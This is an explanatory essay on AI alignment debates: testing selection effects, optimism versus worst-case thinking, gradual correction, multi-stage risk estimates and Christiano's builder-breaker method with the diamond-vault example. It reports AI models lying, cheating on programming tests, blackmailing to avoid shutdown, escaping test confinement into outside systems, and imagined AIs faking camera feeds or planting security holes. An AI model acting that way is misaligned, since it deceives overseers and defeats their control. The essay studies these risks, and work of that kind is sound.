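Pope's objection to the first reason in the table succeeds for the training process. Shlegeris says he confused the first two reasons himself until shortly before he wrote the post. Once a misaligned AI exists, it may look for any route past its developers' checks, so blocking some of the routes achieves little. Gradient descent, however, isn't a search for misaligned models. The risk at that stage depends on how common misaligned models are among those that training could produce, so the mere possibility of one is not enough to reject a method. If half the possible models were aligned, the developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

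This also means that Pope cannot get from "no adversary" to "no serious danger", because bad models might be common for other reasons.

### Faults that pass the tests

An example with invented numbers shows how danger can remain without an adversary. Suppose a developer could train 1,000 models by the same method, each from a different random start. 700 would be sound, 200 would have a fault that usually shows up in testing, and 100 would have a fault that appears only in situations the tests rarely reach. The tests reject 95 per cent of the models with visible faults, 5 per cent of those with hidden faults and none of the sound ones.

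The 805 survivors are 700 sound models, 10 with visible faults and 95 with hidden ones. Testing has cut the share of faulty models from 30 per cent to 13, but the share with hidden faults has risen from 10 per cent to 11.8. Hidden faults now make up 90 per cent of the remaining faults, up from a third. This shift happened because the tests removed mostly models with visible faults, and it didn't require any model to try to pass.

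How much this matters depends on the numbers at the start. The same tests give these results:

| Sound / visible fault / hidden fault, per 1,000 | Survivors with a hidden fault | Share of surviving faults that are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 700 / 200 / 100 | 11.8% | 90% |
| 799 / 200 / 1 | 0.12% | 9% |
| 300 / 200 / 500 | 61% | 98% |
| 10 / 980 / 10 | 14% | 16% |

If only one model in 1,000 has a hidden fault, the developer can mostly ignore the effect, even though the tests are just as bad at finding such faults. If half the models have one, a model that passes is more likely than not to be dangerous. The last row is closest to the critics' view that alignment is a narrow target. In that row, testing raises the share of models with hidden faults from 1 per cent to 14 per cent, and if the developer then removed every visible fault, almost half of the remaining models would have a hidden one.

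In every row, testing barely changes the ratio of sound models to models with hidden faults. In the first row, it rises from 7:1 to about 7.4:1. The developer therefore can't use a clean record on these tests to work out which row applies to her. She would need a different kind of test, or some understanding of what the training method tends to produce.

The example also shows why Pope was right to care about percentages. If a better method turned 50 of the 100 models with hidden faults into sound ones, the share of faulty models among the survivors would fall from 11.8 per cent to 5.9, halving the risk. In computer security, by contrast, closing six of the twelve ways into a computer would not keep out an attacker who knows all twelve.

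Training can make hidden faults more common. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* describes a very capable AI programmer that earns reward for good performance and loses reward when its overseers find a security hole. If it writes a program with a hole they cannot see, they give it full reward and so reinforce the habit. Suppose that sound programs at first outnumber these flawed ones by 16 to 1. If the flaw brings no advantage, both kinds earn equal reward and the ratio stays the same. But if the flaw comes from a shortcut that makes programs faster, the flawed programs earn extra reward. Suppose this raises their number relative to sound ones by 10 per cent in each round. After 50 rounds, the flawed programs will outnumber the sound ones by about 7 to 1.

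Pope advised developers to avoid such results by not rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He acknowledged that this is hard, partly because developers often use a learned reward function whose exact shape they do not know, but he did not think it required an entirely new approach to AI. A critic asked whether the advice amounted to "use the true reward function". Pope replied that he was not proposing anything, only arguing that one of Yudkowsky's examples does not illustrate a failure that matters for alignment. In that example, evolution shaped people to want foods such as honey, and they came to want ice cream. It is still unclear whether ordinary methods can find enough of the bad actions, and this matters most where the AI's work is too difficult for people to check.

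### Where effort makes the most difference

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* continues the dialogue between Coral and Amber. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, sees little need to worry that someone will fool the drones into giving money away, because nobody will program them to do that. Amber hopes that tactful advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent.

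Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice makes his odds five times better, they are still 200,000 to 1 against him. His chance of success has risen from about 0.0001 per cent to 0.0005 per cent. For a project with a 15 per cent chance, Coral thinks it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30 or 80 per cent. The same fivefold improvement in odds would take such a project to 47 per cent.

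The usual formula for this is the logistic function,

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where P is the chance of success and x is the effort made minus the difficulty of the problem, in suitable units. The slope of the curve is

dP/dx = P(1 − P),

which is how much a little more effort raises the chance of success. It is highest at P = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At P = 0.01 or P = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times lower. Extra effort hardly helps a project that is nearly hopeless or nearly safe.

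Shlegeris uses the curve to explain why hopeful people may study bad scenarios. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment is easy, so that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of success. She gives 15 per cent to a middling version of the problem with an even chance, and 5 per cent to a hard version with a 1 per cent chance. Overall she expects success with a probability of about 87 per cent. Suppose that each project she could work on helps with only one version. The value of a little effort is then the probability of that version times the slope:

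- easy: 0.80 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008
- middling: 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.038
- hard: 0.05 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0005

She should work on the middling version, which is worse than she expects. If we swap the 80 and the 5, she becomes a pessimist who puts the probability of success at only 13 per cent. The middling version is now better than she expects, but working on it is still the best choice by a wide margin. Two people with opposite forecasts can therefore have reason to do the same work.

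The conclusion depends on the invented probabilities. If the hopeful researcher gave the middling version less than about 3 per cent, she would do better to work on the easy one. The logistic shape is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how effort affects the chance of aligning a superintelligence. But on Yudkowsky's own curve, a pessimist can't justify planning for the worst case by saying that effort helps most there. Someone who expects failure should instead look for the situations in which success is still possible.

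### Proof of concept

Security professionals worry about false alarms too, and some of them have a rude rule, roughly "proof of concept or get out". A researcher earns no credit for a flaw, however convincing her argument, until she has made the attack work, at least on a toy program. The LessWrong essay *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends the same attitude to alignment researchers.

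According to the essay, it is too easy to invent attacks that sound plausible. Newcomers to security keep finding attacks that almost work but fail because of a small detail that a competent defender had already considered. Incentives make this worse, because people remember warnings that came true and forget those that didn't, so analysts are rewarded for listing everything that might go wrong. Without demonstrations, researchers start "seeing ghosts", a chess expression for imagining attacks that aren't on the board, and may put their effort into the wrong defence.

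In the essay's main example, set in the 1980s, a security researcher warns a programmer that the language C lets outsiders corrupt a computer's memory. The researcher once heard about such attacks at a party. The two discuss an attack that would not normally work and agree on a defence against it. In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The researcher spends eight weeks on it, discovers he had misunderstood the problem, and returns with an attack that works and a better idea of how to stop it. The essay admits that a cleverer attacker would eventually get past this defence too. A demonstration corrects false beliefs about one attack, but it doesn't by itself lead anyone to remove the assumption that makes the whole family of attacks possible.

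It is clear when a password system has been broken, but Pope noted that alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result counts as a break. One theoretical worry is that a self-reinforcing pattern might exploit flaws in a training process and take it over. Someone built a small example of this with 16 dimensions, where the number of dimensions is roughly the number of quantities that training can adjust. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini ran a version with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which were weak evidence that the problem shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Real models are far larger than either example, and the experiments did not settle the argument.

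The demand for evidence has continued. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes predictions about superintelligence without a theory that anyone can test on earlier systems. They don't ask for a working example of a hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable. They ask for a theory that makes risky predictions about present models and gets them right. In their view, the blackmail, cheating and flattery that the book cites look more like human vices than alien drives. They also see no reason to expect that a superintelligent AI will work in surroundings that select its inputs adversarially, so they think that its reactions to contrived prompts show little. (They wrote before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.)

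Their point about inputs seems too strong, since Pope, who shares much of their optimism, had already acknowledged that users choose inputs adversarially. Their request for testable predictions is more reasonable, but some of the feared behaviour may depend on abilities that present models lack. A commenter on the essay argued that if someone can describe a way for a model to deceive its trainers, but current models cannot yet carry it out, their failure to do so is weak evidence about later models. The commenter added that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although its purpose was only to show that the behaviour is possible.

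Waiting for proof can also be too dangerous. One reviewer of the proof-of-concept essay remarked that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence. Coral concedes that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that handles no money, holds no valuable data and can't injure anyone, but it is a bad plan when the first serious failure would destroy the company. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is an extreme case of this, because once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, developers won't get a second attempt. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages in which they can resist control to some extent but can't take over, and that developers will learn from what goes wrong. If they are right, developers will have proof in time to use it, but the proof may come too late if the dangerous behaviour appears only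 shortly before AI systems can take over.

Whether it is fair to demand a demonstration also depends on who is making the claim. A 2023 essay combined Pope's objection with many other arguments and put the chance of friendly AI at more than 99.99999 per cent. When readers objected, its author invoked the proof-of-concept rule against imagined failures. A commenter in the discussion said it is fair to ask for a demonstration from someone who claims that a program has a particular hole. But when someone claims that his own program almost certainly has no holes, the commenter said, a critic can doubt him without naming one, because people so often underestimate how a system can fail. The author later retitled the essay to say that he no longer endorsed that version, though he promised a new one.

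One participant pointed out that Firefox's developers, like OpenBSD's, treat some crashes as security holes before anyone has exploited them. Another replied that the developers can do this because security researchers have already turned thousands of similar bugs into working attacks. Alignment researchers have no comparable record, so they have a harder time knowing which undemonstrated worries deserve the same treatment. The reviewer who did not want a demonstration of superintelligence suggested a gentler rule for such cases, that people should either produce a proof of concept or admit they are unsure.

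## What speaks for looking at ways things could go right?

Somebody had to think of hashing passwords before anyone could look for flaws in the idea. Critics could show that the guarded password file was unsafe, but they still had to work out what to build instead.

Suppose researchers have 100 rough ideas for making advanced AI safe, and three of them would work after a few years of repairs. At the start, nearly all 100 will have an obvious flaw. A critic who rejects every flawed idea will be right about 97 of them, but the field will have nothing to work on. Someone who asks what it would take for each idea to succeed has a better chance of keeping the three, though she will also waste time on many others.

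Looking for a way to succeed can also lead people to an easier problem. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but argues that people don't have to do it themselves. They only need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they have reason to trust, and it can take on the harder problem. Human researchers could still check its work because it would be in their own field. Christiano had lowered the target in a similar way years before. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he wanted people to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as their own, and did not think they had to ensure that all future intelligences are aligned.

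The easier problem may still be too hard. One reader of Leike's post objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Research also involves too many small judgements for anyone to check, such as what to plot or which pattern to follow up. Barak also doesn't think current models are aligned well enough to take over the work. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, with AI as an assistant. He adds that developers cannot wait for AI to solve alignment, because they will keep putting AI to riskier uses in the meantime.

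### Plans that work in some worlds

Worst-case reasoning treats a problem as unsolved if the proposed solution fails in any possible situation. That standard can lead people to dismiss useful plans. The AI researcher Adam Gleave thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that AI safety is as hard as MIRI believes, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave* (2019). He gave a 20 to 30 per cent chance that people would almost certainly solve it by default, which left 60 to 70 per cent for cases in which safety work makes a difference. Under these estimates, a plan that fails only in the hardest cases is well worth having, though someone who thinks those cases are 90 per cent likely will consider it nearly useless.

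In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five relatively hopeful researchers: Gleave, Christiano, Shah, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Christiano spoke of "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that lets a player escape harm. Shah explained in a newsletter summarising four of the interviews that Christiano thought the argument for doom could fail in several places. There might be no problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would prevent disaster. With three independent saving throws, each with an even chance of success, the chance of disaster would be one in eight. But a single cause, such as an AI that deceives everyone, could make several of them fail at once.

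Christiano also had a more abstract argument, based on the expected value of the future (the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their likelihood). Few things can each reduce this value by 10 per cent, since a hundred of them would leave only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of it, or about 0.003 per cent. So he started out doubting that any particular danger is that large. He finally estimated that AI risk does reduce the expected value by roughly 10 per cent, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss.

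A reader of Shah's newsletter asked why the future could not be that bleak. Someone replied by comparing fragile worlds, which face a hundred such dangers, with robust worlds, which face none. They argued that unless fragile worlds are vastly more common, nearly all the expected value is in the robust ones, so people should mostly plan for those. Another commenter objected that this argument is about where value comes from, not what is probable. Someone who falls from a 90-storey building will almost certainly die, even though most of the expected value is in the possibility that a net will catch him.

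The objection is correct. As with the logistic curve, a reason to work on the hopeful cases is not a reason to forecast success.

### Fixing problems as they appear

In 2019, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, was hopeful mainly because he expected people to have time to correct their mistakes. He put an "extremely rough" 90 per cent on advanced AI not causing human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about the long-term future. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he predicted that AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and that researchers would learn from the smaller failures. He gave the example of fairness, where a large amount of research followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime,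 which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

He applied the same reasoning to deception. If an AI ever caused extinction, he thought it would almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system doing the same.

Hanson also expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late. He argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that useful preparation usually starts from a concrete design, and compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. The comparison assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks doubtful. By January 2026, Leike was reporting that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code. Hanson's point about concrete designs holds up better, because researchers now have real systems to study.

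Much also depends on whether progress is gradual. Shah guessed a 70 per cent chance of doom if AI advanced in a sudden jump, though he was very unsure. Since his overall estimate of doom was 10 per cent, this implies that he gave a sudden jump at most about a 14 per cent chance (0.10 / 0.70).

Shah thought a likely crux was whether researchers would solve the problems or apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". By his account, MIRI expected trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work. One newsletter reader agreed with MIRI on this point, describing a strong culture in machine learning of applying random fixes until something seems to work.

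The argument from gradual correction has at least six steps:

1. AI becomes more capable gradually.
2. Dangerous faults appear early, while they can do only limited damage.
3. Developers notice the faults.
4. Developers act on them despite the cost of delay.
5. The repair removes the cause and not only the symptom.
6. The repair still works when AI is strong enough to take over.

Some of the people who argue this way today work for the companies that build the most capable systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, and so treated an early model, GPT-2, with far more caution than its abilities seemed to require. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current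 one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a fault may have to do visible harm before anyone acts on it.

Leike has some of the best evidence that misbehaviour in models can be fixed. In early 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo, because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were lying, cheating on programming tests and, in staged scenarios, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour by having one AI system try to provoke it in another while a third judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Some fairly simple additions to training reduced one class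 of misbehaviour, which Leike calls agentic misalignment, to essentially zero.

These are a developer's own results on a test that Leike calls very imperfect. Models sometimes behave better because they can tell they are being tested. Leike thinks this explains little of the progress, because when Anthropic removed training data that had made one model better at spotting tests, the model also became less misaligned. A bigger limitation is that alignment is still what Leike calls "on easy mode", since people can understand what current models produce. The faults that remain after testing can also be mostly hidden ones, as in the example of the 1,000 trained models.

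Other researchers share Leike's view of current models but worry more about the next ones. Barak agrees that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He thinks the most important good news is that models show little scheming or collusion, so developers can use them to monitor one another. Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

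Shah now heads alignment and safety work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that he still expected people to foresee many of the problems and deal with them. The good behaviour of current models did not reassure him much, because his original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can't follow. He also acknowledged that the sixth step is difficult, because an AI that knows when it will become strong enough to take over could behave well until then.

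Two other things Shah said in the same interview make the second and fifth steps look less secure. In the highlights that Wiblin published, he expects abilities to grow smoothly but says that a model's tendency to misbehave can change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. He also says that a change meant to improve safety can make a model worse at many other things it has to do well, so a company can make only a few such changes at a time. The quickest fixes for problems after release are mostly filters outside the model, which leave the cause in place. Developers can try to remove the cause from the next model, but they then have to choose that fix over many others.

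### What happened in 2026

In 2019, Gleave said several things would worry him more, including a race between countries, evidence that speculative technical problems were real, and major catastrophes involving AI. He added that catastrophes would also draw more attention to the risks. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) described harms such as deception and AI-assisted crime as increasingly visible.

The next year was a harder test of the idea that people fix problems as they appear. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents they were testing had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Both companies paused some training. After more trouble in September, OpenAI paused further work and reportedly shelved the release of a new model.

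Optimists can claim that much of this went as Shah predicted. The failures came before AI could take over, people found out about them, and companies accepted costly delays. This is some evidence against the view that developers will always redeploy and hope for the best.

Pessimists can reply that the agents were supposed to be confined when they reached the outside world, so the developers were wrong about their own safeguards. Trouble also continued after the first pause. A pause only gives people time to fix the problem, and nobody can yet say whether the eventual fixes will work on more capable agents.

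Both sides had expected visible trouble at some point, so the events should not change either side's view much. Suppose someone gives even odds to the optimists' and the pessimists' accounts, and thinks there was a 70 per cent chance of seeing such incidents and pauses if the optimists are right and a 50 per cent chance if the pessimists are. Her confidence in the optimists should then rise to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58 per cent. Someone who had been certain that no company would ever pause, or who had trusted the test environments completely, should change her mind more. It would be more informative if the next generation of agents stayed within their limits in situations they had not been specifically trained for.

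The pauses may matter more as evidence of how hard companies will try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thought political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. Barak is more doubtful about governments. He thinks they are failing to prepare, and he did not consider a general pause in AI development feasible. A few companies temporarily pausing some of their work is much less than either of them had in mind.

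### Bets with limited losses

A sensible rule would be to act on optimism when the possible loss is limited and the possible gain is large. If a bet gains G when it succeeds and loses L when it fails, it is worth taking when its chance of success p satisfies

p > L / (G + L).

If a research idea would gain ten units by succeeding and lose one by failing, it needs only about a 9 per cent chance of success to break even. If failure would lose 1,000 units instead, it needs more than 99 per cent. Repeated risks also compound, so a developer who takes a 5 per cent risk of ruin 20 times has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving.

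The rule explains why the same researcher can be generous with a new idea in the laboratory and strict about it before release. But people can misjudge how limited a loss is. The developers whose agents broke into outside systems thought they were running tests, not risky deployments. Research can also do harm without any leak if a weak safety method looks good enough that someone releases a dangerous model.

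Refusing a bet can also do great harm. A safety method that fails in 30 per cent of cases may still be the right choice if the alternative is to deploy the same system without one. Optimists often assume this situation, because they expect somebody to build advanced AI whatever more cautious people do. The rule therefore has to compare the bet with what would happen otherwise, which people also disagree about.

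It also matters who bears the loss. Shah argued in 2019 that companies would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, and racing would gain them only a little more power. He said he would be more worried if companies disagreed about whether the risk was real. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will expect a limited loss where others expect an unlimited one, so under the rule it should go ahead.

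OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* concedes that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and says the company would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. OpenAI's 2025 post mentions possible responses, such as testing in secure settings or limiting access to trusted users. These responses make the rule easier to follow because they reduce what the developers stand to lose before they know whether their optimism is justified.

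### Six steps at 80 per cent

Suppose that each of the six steps in the argument from gradual correction has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so disaster is likely if safety requires all of them.

Suppose a different writer lists six things that must happen before AI can cause a disaster, and gives each an 80 per cent chance. The chance of disaster is then 26 per cent, and the chance of safety is 74 per cent. Both writers use the same arithmetic and may be honest and careful, but their results differ because they made different assumptions about whether safety or disaster requires a long series of successes.

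Either writer may also have left out other routes to safety. If gradual correction failed, people might still be lucky, for example if powerful models turned out to be aligned anyway. If the chance of such luck were 30 per cent whenever the six steps failed, the chance of safety would be 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.30, or about 48 per cent.

The steps may also depend on one another. Imagine that there is an even chance that the world is forgiving, in which case each step has a 99 per cent chance, and otherwise each has 61 per cent. Seen separately, every step still has an 80 per cent chance. But the chance that all six hold is

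0.5 × 0.99⁶ + 0.5 × 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.50,

almost twice the answer from simple multiplication. The right figure for the sixth step is its probability in a world where the first five have already held, and that world is probably a forgiving one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

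| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
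| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky calls one way such estimates go wrong the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them until the event looks very unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks people do this badly for three reasons. They don't properly imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had happened, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 per cent, and they forget other routes to the same result. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him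 about a 50 per cent chance at each, and so a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove that forecast wrong, but a candidate who had survived the first few stages would clearly have been stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chances in the later ones should have been higher.

The criticism describes mistakes that people can make but does not show that Carlsmith made them. He estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplying such estimates is valid. His individual numbers may still be too low, and he may have missed other routes to catastrophe. Nate Soares, in his review of Carlsmith's work, put the risk at more than three in four. Carlsmith's six numbers have a geometric mean of 61 per cent, while Soares's total requires a mean of about 96 per cent. They disagree mostly about how likely the premises are, so a better method of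 multiplication would not resolve the disagreement.

Shah, too, doubts the premises. He agrees that developers might accidentally train an AI to deceive them. But developers train AIs on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month, and he thinks such training is more likely to produce an AI that grabs reward within that time than one that wants to take over the world. This is a reason to lower particular numbers in the table, and it doesn't depend on the number of stages.

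In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares also argues that disaster doesn't need a long series of events. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and a good one requires many things to go right at once. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI well, researchers have to solve the technical problem, and the organisation with the AI has to make good decisions. He calls ruin scenarios disjunctive because a failure in any of these areas is enough for ruin. Shah used the same word in his 2025 interview to describe his separate reasons for hope.

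Christiano's and Soares's descriptions are logically compatible. If one route to disaster needs events A, B and C, preventing any one of them blocks that route, so Christiano can call each chance to do so a saving throw. But if there are many such routes, people have to block every one, so Soares can say that safety needs a long list of successes. Estimating the probability of disaster would require knowing how many routes there are, how likely each is, and how often the same cause opens or closes several of them. Adding items to a list of failures or hopes does not provide this information.

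### What people leave off the list

Even a careful list may omit important items without readers noticing. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978, in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Theirs divided a car's failure to start into branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They asked people to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

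Some participants saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The researchers used the answers of people who had seen the full tree to work out how large that branch should have become.

| Who saw the shortened tree, and what it left out | "All other problems" with the full tree | Shortened tree, actual | Shortened tree, if people had noticed |
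|---|---|---|---|
| General participants: starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| General participants: battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Experienced mechanics: starting system, ignition, vandalism | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group moved only about 16 per cent of the missing probability to the last branch, the second moved about 28 per cent, and even the mechanics moved only about 41 per cent. The participants gave most of the missing share to the causes they could see, which made those causes look more important than they were. In another version, the researchers split one branch into two, and people gave the two parts together more weight than they had given the whole.

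The experiment cannot show how large the error is for AI, because cars are familiar machines and the participants were not defending a theory about them. But it gives reason to expect the same error in forecasts of both success and disaster. People who read a list of six ways AI could go wrong will tend to underestimate the likelihood of the ways left out, and so will people who read a list of six ways it could go right. A writer can also make either outcome seem more likely, perhaps without meaning to, by breaking it into more detailed parts.

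A forecaster can reduce the problem by including a branch for everything else and giving it more probability than feels natural. She can also ask someone who disagrees with her to add branches before she assigns probabilities, since the mechanics' results suggest that her own expertise won't be enough.

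## How does the builder and breaker method test a safety proposal?

The builder and breaker method separates the search for a proposal that works from the search for ways it could fail. A builder proposes a way to make AI safe, a breaker describes a situation in which it fails, and the builder then repairs the proposal or starts again. Two people can take the roles, or one person can alternate between them. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the method in 2021 as the way he does alignment research.

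### What counts as a break

Christiano wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most methods for preventing this depend on unsettled facts about neural networks, such as what the networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He looks for a training method that would work however those facts turn out. He drops a proposal as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI or costs so much that developers who used it could not compete.

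In Christiano's simplest example, an AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out whichever plan leads to a video they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. Some plans would gain it influence in ways no person would notice, and it could then make the cameras show convincing fake scenes. These would look better than any real outcome, so the AI chooses one of those plans. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain. He rejected the method anyway, because the story didn't contradict anything he knew about the world.

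In a failure story, the breaker has to explain what the AI has learned, why training would favour or at least allow it, and how it leads to serious deception. The story can start out vague, but the breaker must be able to add detail on request. For the camera story, Christiano suggested that the AI might change some configuration files to create a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

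Sometimes the extra detail exposes a contradiction in the breaker's story, and the story fails. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, including the computer that holds its own data. But no computer can simulate a world that contains it in that much detail, so the story was impossible. He then replaced the atoms with less detailed concepts that were still unfamiliar to people. He could find no contradiction in the new version, so it still counted against the proposal.

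Christiano accepts such stories even when they are very improbable, partly because this saves time. It is easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it will usually behave, and simple imaginary cases are easier to reason about than real networks. A method that survives every such story should also work without anyone having to forecast what AI will be like. Shlegeris lists wanting a general solution like this as a reason for worst-case thinking.

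Many people told Christiano that real networks are far messier than the ones in his stories. He replied that he had not seen a safety method that works because a network is messy, so a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too.

The search can end well in two ways. If researchers find a precise method for which they can't tell any failure story, they should build it and see how it works. They may instead combine their failure stories into a general account of why alignment is so hard, which would at least show what further assumption about the world a solution needs.

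Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, based on what he called a soup of optimistic intuitions. The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he thought theoretical problems surprisingly often have either a solution or a clear reason why there is none. He also felt that egregious misalignment was an extreme and somewhat strange way to fail, which competent designers should be able to avoid.

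One commenter called that description bizarre, since both of them agreed that any simple training scheme would end this way. Another compared AI to bridges. Most possible designs would fall down, but anyone who bet that real bridges would stay up would win money. The reply was that somebody has to be able to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody could do that for AI. Christiano explained that if a program he wrote started searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would assume he had made an avoidable mistake, as with badly insecure software.

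Christiano's 25 to 50 per cent is not the chance that AI will be safe, because researchers could fail to think of a story of how a proposal fails if they share a blind spot, like the designer who cannot break his own cipher. He hoped for convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a break, but didn't expect a proof of safety. He expected the practical work after that to be far larger than the theory.

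### The diamond and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, played the game on a single problem and published the rounds. An AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. The AI then looks for actions after which the diamond will appear safe on camera. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

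The predictor must in some sense contain information about the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. So the developers attach a second part, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal calculations, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They want a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information into human terms, but they might get a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

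To win a round, the breaker has to describe a reporter that the proposed training could produce and that gives a clearly wrong answer even though the AI knows better. The AI must understand the question, and the question must be about something plain and physical. Cases where people could dispute whether the answer was wrong don't count. Swapping a diamond for a fake is a good case because the AI has to know about the swap to predict the video.

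The builder first proposes training the reporter on scenes that people understand completely, in the hope that it will also be honest about harder ones. This assumes that the reporter learns honesty from the easy scenes. The breaker points out that a human simulator would give the same answers in those scenes as a direct translator, which is the honest reporter. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes. If every label is right, both reporters score 1,000, so the scores don't favour the honest one. If a trick fools the labellers in ten scenes, the human simulator still scores 1,000 because it predicts their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 990.

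Next, the builder has one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and label the results. The operator knows what she did, so her labels are right even when an observer would be wrong. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated the observer would now lose marks. This repair assumes that a dishonest reporter reasons no better than the observer, so the breaker describes one that checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter gets full marks in training, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows, such as an odd property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

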